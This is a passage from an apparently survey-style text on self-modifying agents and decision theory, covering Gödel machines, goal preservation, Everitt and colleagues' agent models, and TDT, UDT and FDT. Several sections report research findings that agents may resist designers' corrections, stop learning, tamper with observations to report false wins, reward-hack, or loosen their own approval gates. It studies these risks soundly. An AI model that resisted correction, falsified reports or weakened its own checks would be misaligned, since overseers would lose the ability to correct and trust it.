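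The searcher looks for proofs by running many small proof-writing programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the memory currently contains, so it can't insert an invalid step. Shorter techniques get a larger share of the running time. The searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable technique would take alone, although the constant can be enormous.

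A technique can also write a candidate for the machine's next program. The machine then needs to prove a target theorem about that candidate:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

If the switchbit, a single bit in memory, is 1 at time t₁, the candidate takes over. Otherwise, the present program continues and keeps searching for other candidates. The target theorem therefore means that switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Once the searcher has proved it, a built-in routine checks that enough time remains before t₁, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁, and runs the candidate. The candidate can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher, but not hardware-controlled variables such as the clock.

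The proof doesn't have to establish the exact utility of either option. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to carry out, it may be easy to prove the rewrite worthwhile without knowing how much reward the machine will eventually receive.

### What the optimality theorem leaves out

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that this machine does not miss a better improvement by accepting the first small one it finds. Whenever the machine proves the target theorem and switches, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This holds for any utility function that the axioms can express, assuming the axioms are consistent. The proof is short because the machine chooses between switching and continuing, and the value of continuing already includes every candidate that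 the searcher might find later.

Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward an hour and has 100 hours left. It finds a candidate program that would earn 2 units an hour but has no proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching, it will find a program ten hours from now that earns 3 units an hour. Switching now would earn 200 units and continuing would earn 10 + 270 = 280, so the target theorem is false and the machine should keep searching. A candidate that earns 2 units an hour and keeps the searcher would earn 20 + 270 = 290, so the machine should switch to that one if it can prove this.

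The guarantee is only that a rewrite beats what the machine's existing searcher would go on to find, so a machine with a slow searcher may accept a modest improvement. The axioms must be true as well as consistent, because a machine whose axioms misdescribe the environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so the machine must ignore real improvements that are unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts this and replies that humans can't do much about such improvements either. But people often test a change and adopt it without proof that it is an improvement. The machine can use test results only if its axioms let it derive a theorem about expected utility from them. The Löbian obstacle would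 also make it especially hard for the machine to approve a candidate that will itself act on proofs.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a machine of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements. In the paper's model, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Replacing a program is an improvement if the old one scores 0 and the new one scores 1. Confirming this may require establishing that the old program would run forever, and no procedure can list exactly the programs that do. A procedure can, however, list every improvement that a fixed proof system can prove. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would give a complete list of improvements, which is impossible.

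Replacing proof with some other automatic test doesn't avoid the problem. For any test that always returns a verdict, Moser and colleagues construct a candidate that runs the test on itself. The candidate outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way. They acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber had already argued that Rice's theorem was mostly irrelevant, because it concerns functions with infinitely many inputs and a real machine will meet only a limited number of events. The 2026 results partly support him. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a test can run them all and find one that scores higher within the limit, if there is one. But the guarantee then covers only the time-limited score.

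*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims to prove that a self-improvement program based on introspection is equivalent to a Gödel machine, which would extend the global optimality theorem to that program. The program would then inherit both the theorem's guarantee and its conditions.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function, but it evaluates each rewrite using its current utility function. In 2008, Omohundro applied similar reasoning to any goal-directed agent. An agent's current goal is more likely to be achieved if its later versions share that goal, so he concluded that any sufficiently intelligent system has a basic drive to preserve its goals.

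The argument assumes that the agent can foresee how the change would affect its later behaviour and judges the resulting future by its current goals. It also assumes that the change has no other effects. A machine that wants paperclips would have good reason to give up that goal if someone credibly offered to make a billion paperclips in return.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in 2011, and Bill Hibbard in 2012, studied formal models of agents whose actions can change how they will choose later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) lists reward hacking and self-termination among the failures that Orseau and Ring documented. Hibbard formalised one version of Omohundro's argument by showing that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. A policy specifies the agent's action for everything it might observe. Other optimal policies might still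 modify themselves, and an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily could follow one of them. Everitt and colleagues wanted a result about all optimal policies, so that things "cannot go wrong".

### Three ways to value a future self

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses an ordinary action at every step, along with either the policy or the utility function it will use at the next step. The environment then returns an observation. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by allowing any such modification at any time. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so utility one step later counts γ times as much.

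The outcome depends on how the agent values its options. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's choice including any modification, and h′ the history after the next observation. The current utility function and policy are u and π, and those at the next step are u′ and π′. The three value functions are:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

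Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′)]

V is the value of the future if the named policy chooses the actions, and each agent calculates it by applying its own formula recursively. A hedonistic agent scores each later step with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent keeps using its current utility function, but predicts its future as though its current policy will stay in control even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that any new policy it adopts will choose its later actions.

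Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and each game counts γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights add up to 10. Suppose also that the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries, but only 10% after the modification, when it has no reason to prefer one move to another. The modification takes effect after the first game, so the agent plays that game properly in either case.

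| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keep |

All three agents calculate that keeping the utility function is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The hedonistic agent values replacing it at 10 because the new utility function will score every game as 1. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games, so it sees no difference between keeping and replacing the function. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the first game and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from the rest, for a total of 1.5. Any agent that enters the command really gets 1.5, measured by the original utility function.

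The theorems generalise the rows of this table. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt a utility function that returns the maximum, even if the agent accurately predicts its own later behaviour. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident.

For realistic agents, they prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. At each step of the proof, the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a policy that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, adopting that policy has strictly lower expected value than keeping the original one, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The agent may still modify itself in harmless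 ways, such as adopting faster code that behaves identically. A policy it adopts may also behave badly in situations it will never reach.

Everitt and his co-authors call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function is defined as expected utility under the agent's original utility function. The result is still useful because it identifies the conditions Omohundro's argument depends on. An agent can lose its goals if it mispredicts the effects of a modification or judges them by its future utility function.

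The theorem also requires that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its modifications, except through the ordinary actions they lead to. Newcomb's problem violates this condition if the predictor studies the agent's code after Monday's rewrite. The rewrite then changes what the agent will find in the opaque box, even if the agent does nothing else differently on Monday. The theorem doesn't apply to this case, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself.

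Even where the theorem applies, protecting the current utility function can be undesirable. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a wrong utility function. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore that lowers its expected utility. The agent may still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, because this changes the agent's observations without changing its utility function.

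*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the resistance to correction with a procedure that turns a goal into another goal whose optimal policies accept updates. The procedure works as long as the original goal places no value on its own survival. If the environment treats the two goals alike apart from the chance that each survives, some optimal policy for the new goal otherwise behaves like an optimal policy for the old one. This is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents. Because they protect whatever utility function they start with, a designer who wants them to accept correction has to build that into the initial goal.

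### Agents that fall slightly short of the best choice

The realistic agent never makes a mistake in choosing its actions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent fall short of the best available choice. An ε-optimiser makes a choice whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the maximum. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no agent's expected discounted utility can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

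They prove that if the agent is an ε-optimiser at the start and can modify itself, then by step t its expected loss from that point on can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The bound is exact up to a factor of γ and follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 may tolerate a loss of ε / γ^(t−1) at step t.

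With γ = 0.9, the agent can expect at most 10. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. To show how this happens, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose policies each hand over to the next. With these numbers, the agent acts perfectly for 44 steps and earns nothing afterwards. At the first step, everything after step 44 is worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so losing all of it is within the permitted error.

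Steeper discounting makes the decline faster. Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. If people really care less about later utility, the total loss never exceeds ε by their own standard. But designers may have added the discount factor only because planning far ahead is hard to compute, in which case they would care about step 45 as much as step 1.

When Tětek and colleagues compare self-modifying agents with agents that can't modify themselves, they assume that an unmodified ε-optimiser stays within ε of the best choice in every situation it reaches. A fixed policy of working for 44 steps and then stopping would look as good from the first step as self-modification does, and would do as badly later. Self-modification is dangerous in their model because the agent applies its standard once and can then hand control to a successor that doesn't meet it.

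Errors of knowledge turn out differently. An agent that optimises perfectly, but with a slightly wrong utility function, beliefs or discount factor, can lose no more by being able to modify itself than it could lose anyway. It continues to do what is best by its own lights, so it never adopts a policy that it considers worse. Tětek and colleagues give bounds for each case:

| Error | Maximum loss | Example |
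|---|---|---|
| Utility at each step wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 for ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 |
| Probabilities of the next observation wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10 for ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 |
| Discount factor γ below the correct γ* | Depends on γ and γ* | About 87 out of 100 for γ = 0.9, γ* = 0.99 |

These losses don't grow over time, but they can be large. An agent that discounts by 0.9 when it should use 0.99 can lose most of the available value from the start. When an agent has several kinds of error at once, the bounds on their losses add up, and only the part due to imperfect optimisation grows with time.

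Setting ε to 0 recovers the theorem about realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They say a counterexample to the stronger version is easy to find, but they don't give one. The correction makes no difference under the stated assumptions, because both papers allow only finitely many observations at each step, all with positive probability. Every possible history up to a finite step therefore has positive probability.

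All these bounds describe the worst case, and an actual agent might decline slowly or not at all. The model also omits any way for people to correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues wonder whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that the same errors could affect its reasoning about this.

### Losses that the approving calculation doesn't measure

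Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly test their rewrites instead of proving them good. This brings back the risk that errors will accumulate over repeated rewrites. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting the total chance of error across the whole series of tests. For example, the first test might have a 2.5% chance of approving a change that isn't an improvement, with the chance halving for each later test. The chance of ever approving such a change then stays below 5%, however long the series continues. Later tests need stronger evidence, so they reject more real improvements.

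This controls errors relative to whatever the tests measure, but the measure itself can be misleading. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no trickery by the candidates and no random error. A program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Its first replacement solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one wrongly. The next solves two quickly, six slowly and two wrongly. After five replacements, each of which passed an accurate test, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only five of the ten tasks. The test misses these losses because they lie beyond the time limit, whereas the ε-optimiser's losses lie so far in the future that discounting gives them little weight. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

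A rewrite can also damage an agent's ability to learn. Wang and colleagues consider an agent that changes the family of prediction rules it chooses from. Suppose it separates points on a line into two classes using polynomials, and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit to its current data. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, including random ones, so a good fit eventually stops being evidence that the rule will classify new points correctly. They measure a family's capacity by the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. They prove that an agent can still learn reliably from a limited amount of data, whatever its source, if and only if the combined family of all the rules it might reach has finite capacity.

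Under one proposal, the agent accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must lower error on separate validation data by a set margin beyond what sampling error could explain, and the new rules must belong to a family whose capacity the designers capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the agent will make at most ten changes.

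The guarantee holds only while the gates stay in place. An agent that can edit them may have reason to loosen them, since that would let through changes that raise its utility. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for standards of behaviour that people can test independently of the rule under revision. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or allowing only edits to them that provably preserve the cap on capacity. They acknowledge that whatever protects the gates would also need protection, and they don't claim to have solved this problem.

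## Choosing a policy instead of an act: timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (2009 to 2019)

An agent may want to rewrite itself before it meets a predictor because its present decision rule will reject what it wants its later self to do. It would have no reason to rewrite itself if its rule already recommended that behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Nate Soares developed three theories intended to provide such a rule. All three treat a decision as the output of a procedure that runs in the agent and may also run in a copy of the agent or in a predictor's model of it. The agent chooses as if it settled the output everywhere the procedure runs.

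Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are working properly, it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other still shows 7336.

Suppose an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. An agent who regards the two choices as a single output compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

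### Timeless decision theory

Before publishing his theory in full, Yudkowsky summarized it online in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as advice to choose as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. His longer *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presents the theory as an extension of causal graphs. Timeless decision theory (TDT) adds nodes for the results of computations, which an agent can be unsure about, as people are unsure of a long sum before they work it out. One of these nodes represents the agent's own decision. Arrows run from it to the agent's act and to any accurate prediction of that act, so a TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

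TDT doesn't respond to every correlation. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a simple version of evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the gene. A TDT agent smokes, because the gene doesn't compute or predict the agent's decision. Yudkowsky defended this distinction by pointing out that a CDT agent would bind itself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, so the two problems differ even by CDT's own standard.

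Yudkowsky also claimed that a CDT or EDT agent would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if it could. But a TDT agent may also want to change. Before it picks an act, it updates its beliefs on everything it has observed, and this causes trouble in a problem that, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009.

### The counterfactual mugging

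In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all of this.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

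Before the toss, any agent that values money in this way would want to be one that pays. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates on the result compares losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses. Agents that follow CDT, EDT or TDT all refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that the self-modification this encourages is inherently risky.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If Omega is right with probability q whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying is worth 50q − 5 dollars in advance and refusing is worth 50 − 50q dollars, so paying is better when q is above 0.55.

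This case is more demanding than Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller who pays the driver has already been rescued, but an agent that pays Omega gets nothing and knows that it never will. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of this as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves, since the agent on heads gives up $10 so that the agent it would have been on tails can have $100.

### Updateless decision theory

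In August 2009, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a rule that pays. He imagined a program with source code S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world that runs S or equivalent code on X will get Y.

The designer gives the agent a list of world-programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output, the agent estimates how likely each of those runs would be if S returned that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

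In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100, Omega asks for all of it, and the reward is $10,000. The heads branch of the world-program runs S on the input "heads", while the tails branch runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on "heads". The agent's output on "heads" therefore affects both branches. It ends up with $0 or $10,100 if it pays, an average of $5,050, and keeps $100 either way if it refuses.

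The agent still responds to evidence, although it never explicitly updates its beliefs. Dai also considered an agent that must predict the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls. After two reds, it does best to assign a 3/8 probability to the next ball being red, exactly as an agent that updates would. Its prediction after two reds affects its score only in runs that begin with two reds, so it can ignore the other runs when choosing that prediction. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent can't ignore the tails branch when choosing what to do on heads, because Omega's prediction depends on that choice.

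This theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), and Dai's first version as UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues write it as

π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E[u | π\*(o) = a]

Here o is the observation, a is an action available after it, u is utility, and π\* is the agent's policy. The expectation uses the agent's prior beliefs, so it measures how good the agent would expect the world to be, judged in advance, if it were to respond to o with a.

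Dai acknowledged two large gaps. The agent needs to estimate the consequences of its output without being able to work out everything that follows logically from it. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that does this. The agent's designers must also translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### The two-button game

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, even when nobody is predicting it. Demski and colleagues describe a game in which an agent chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows the rules throughout.

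A UDT 1.0 agent makes the two choices after different observations, "first round" and "second round", and considers them one at a time. Suppose the agent assigns prior probability q to choosing green in the other round. Green is then worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better if q is below 1/3. An agent that expects itself to choose red will choose red both times and get $5. Its expectation will be correct, and it will have no reason to change either choice separately. If the experimenter didn't say which round it was, a single output would determine both choices and the agent would choose green.

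Some UDT 1.0 agents will choose green anyway, because they have priors that favour it. But the theory does nothing to ensure this. In February 2010, Dai corrected the problem by having the agent choose its whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax_π E[u | π\* = π]

This is UDT 1.1. In the button game it compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and picks green both times. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a procedure that finds the best policy before receiving any input and afterwards only looks up what to do. Finding that policy takes a lot of computation, since with two actions and 100 possible observations there are more than 10³⁰ policies to compare.

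An agent using UDT 1.1 already follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to, so it should gain nothing by rewriting itself, although proving this requires a fairness assumption.

An agent that chooses whole policies can still give in to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will do so only if the copy shows that the agent would pay. A version of CDT that chooses policies still pays, for the same reason that "son of CDT" takes both boxes when the predictor works from an old copy. To refuse, it would also have to recognise that the copy's output and its own must match.

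### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) combines the graphs of TDT with the updateless treatment of observations. They write CDT and FDT as follows, where P is the agent's probabilities, G its graph, x its observation and V the value of the outcome:

CDT: argmaxₐ E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

CDT varies the physical act, while FDT varies the output of the decision function. Anything else that depends on this output changes with it, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. CDT also conditions on having seen the observation x, whereas FDT uses x only to select which output to vary, so an FDT agent still considers possibilities in which it would have seen something else.

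In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. Assume the agent sees both boxes full, and would take both if B were empty. Under FDT, taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The FDT agent therefore takes only B, even though it can see that the million is already there. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes if they saw the million, so the predictor usually leaves box B empty for them.

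FDT also differs from EDT in a problem about termites. An honest predictor writes to a homeowner who may have an infestation that would cost $1,000,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has no termites and the owner will respond by paying $1,000, or if it has termites and the owner won't pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because its decision affects whether it gets the letter but not whether it has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $100,000, and a policy of paying costs $900 more.

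| Theory | What the agent chooses | Counterfactual mugging | Two-button game |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | An act, after updating on the observation | Refuses | May choose red |
| UDT 1.0 | A response to one observation, using its prior | Pays | May choose red |
| UDT 1.1 | A whole policy, using its prior | Pays | Chooses green |
| FDT, as in the formula above | An output for one observation, using its prior | Pays | May choose red |

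Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies and would choose green. They left it out of the paper because it makes no difference to the problems they discuss there. The remaining difference from UDT, as Demski and colleagues describe it, is that UDT conditions on its choice, as EDT does, whereas FDT intervenes on it, as CDT does.

### Do such agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Consider a blackmailer who can run a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, so they get blackmailed. An FDT agent refuses, provided the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than 0.1% of the time.

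Suppose her error rate is 0.09% and she considers 10,000 agents of each kind. The 10,000 CDT agents pay $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. She mistakenly blackmails nine of the FDT agents, who refuse and lose $9 million in total. The FDT agents do better as a group, but each of those nine would have saved $999,000 by paying.

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) considers the position of someone like those nine. He imagines that you are being blackmailed, that you can escape ruin with a single payment of $1, and that you will never face a similar situation again. People who refuse to pay rarely get blackmailed, but he thinks it would be insane to refuse for that reason, because you already are being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its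 judgement from neutral premises.

One reader replied that if the blackmailer were a perfect predictor, an FDT agent could never be in this position. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is very reliable but not perfect. Another reader argued that you can't be sure you are the real victim and not part of the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical.

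In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill objects to FDT with a case in which you must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because a simulation of you took the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under FDT, you should take the left box unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶, because an agent that would take the left box even on seeing a bomb will almost certainly never see one, and it saves $100. MacAskill argues that when you know the outcome of each act, you should choose the act with the better outcome.

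Defenders can reply that almost everyone with this policy benefits from it, just as most of the FDT agents benefit from their policy towards blackmail. Whether this is a good reply depends on what a decision theory is for. An agent choosing its own code before the prediction should compare policies, so MacAskill's case gives it no reason to avoid FDT. An FDT agent facing the bomb wouldn't want to switch to CDT either, since by its own calculation that would cost it $100. But as with Lewis's inductive methods, a rule that is best by its own standard may still be a bad rule, and critics think this is true of FDT. Schmied hopes that reframing FDT's recommendations as cooperation with one's past self will make them seem less absurd.

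Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT does worse than CDT even though no unlucky prediction is involved. You are deciding whether to have children, which would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose life is worth 100 to you without children and 40 with them, and that there is a 70% chance you wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against having them. Under FDT, not having children is then worth 30 (a 30% chance of 100) and having them is worth 40, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father gets 100.

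A reader objected that if every generation were certain to reason alike, the first ancestor to face the choice would be miserable without any such justification. But Schwarz's case requires only that the father probably followed FDT. The outcome depends on another person's choice, as it does for the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. A defender who called Schwarz's case unfair for that reason would have to say the same about the twins' case.

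Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only on fair problems, and they say they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. They admit that fairness is hard to define. If someone punishes everyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, that agent always loses and others may win. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet it seems unfair. Schwarz doubts that there is a definition of fairness, other than one designed for the purpose, under which FDT always wins.

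Better prediction can also hurt an updateless agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The person expects the agent to predict their choice and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compared FDT with other theories in a simulation of evolution, and reports that it also performs well on classical problems in game theory. The results of such a comparison depend on which problems the agents face. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT in a world like ours, but he would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak. This agent would cooperate with its twin and refuse to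 pay blackmailers. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a situation he thinks almost never arises. It would lack many of the ordinary reasons for an agent to replace its decision rule, but Newcomb's problem would still give it one.

### What would follow if a program did something else

An agent using FDT has to work out what would be different if its decision function, a fixed piece of mathematics, had a different output. Philosophers call an impossible supposition like this a counterpossible. The agent can do the calculation if it is given a graph showing what depends on the function, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how an agent could construct such a graph from observation. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

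The agent would need to recognise its own procedure wherever it occurs. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it could do this if a copy were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It might be computing a different function, or the same one in a different notation.

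MacAskill also considers a predictor who relies only on a statistical tendency, such as Scots taking one box and the English taking both. Her prediction doesn't depend on your decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate she is. If she gradually began to model your reasoning a little as well, FDT would at some point switch to recommending one box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which might make the change less abrupt. But they have no general method for measuring how much dependence remains.

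Schwarz also points out that when mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If suppositions in FDT worked this way, the false supposition that FDT recommends two boxes would imply that box B is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. He asks why an agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind that takes one box, since such an agent could exist.

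Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor expecting that function to do something it doesn't do. Schwarz's version may avoid this by supposing a different agent altogether, but it would still need a rule for which facts about the predictor to change.

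### Spurious proofs

Another approach is to have the agent prove the consequences of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses this alongside the use of graphs. The agent has the source code of its environment and of itself, and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, the outcome is o". It doesn't need a graph, because a proof about the environment will take account of any copies of the agent in it. But in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a statement about an action the agent doesn't take may be true only because the agent doesn't take it.

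The five-and-ten problem shows how this can mislead an agent. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

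1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. Its code then makes it take the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because its condition is false.
4. Therefore, if the agent finds a proof of S, then S is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by examining the code.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.

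S is therefore provable. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result for a finite search, if the limit is high enough. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its logic is sound and S is true, but S is a very poor guide to what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10.

Changing the order of the search solves this particular problem. Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version of UDT starts with the best outcome and looks for any policy that provably leads to it, then moves on to the next best outcome. Here it would first look for a way to get $10 and find that taking the $10 bill works. If the proof system could prove that the agent won't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false condition. The agent would then take the action, and the system would have proved something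 false. A sound system therefore can't prove in advance that the agent will reject an option.

This version needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so no real computer could run it. It can also fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the outputs "High", "Med" and "Low" would be worth 3, 2 and 1. The system can prove that the program doesn't output "Med", so it can also prove that outputting "Med" would be worth 3, and it may recommend "Med".

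The Troll Bridge problem, which Abram Demski described in 2019 and credited to Sam Eisenstat, is harder to avoid. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if the bridge collapses. A troll will destroy the bridge only if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent, meaning it can prove a contradiction. If the system is consistent, crossing is safe. The agent chooses the action for which it can prove the best outcome.

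1. Suppose the system proves that crossing leads to −10, but the agent crosses anyway.
2. It would do this only if the system had also proved that crossing leads to something better.
3. The two proofs together imply that the agent doesn't cross. But the system can also prove that it does cross, by working through its code. The system is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll destroys the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.
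5. Therefore, if the system proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that crossing leads to −10.

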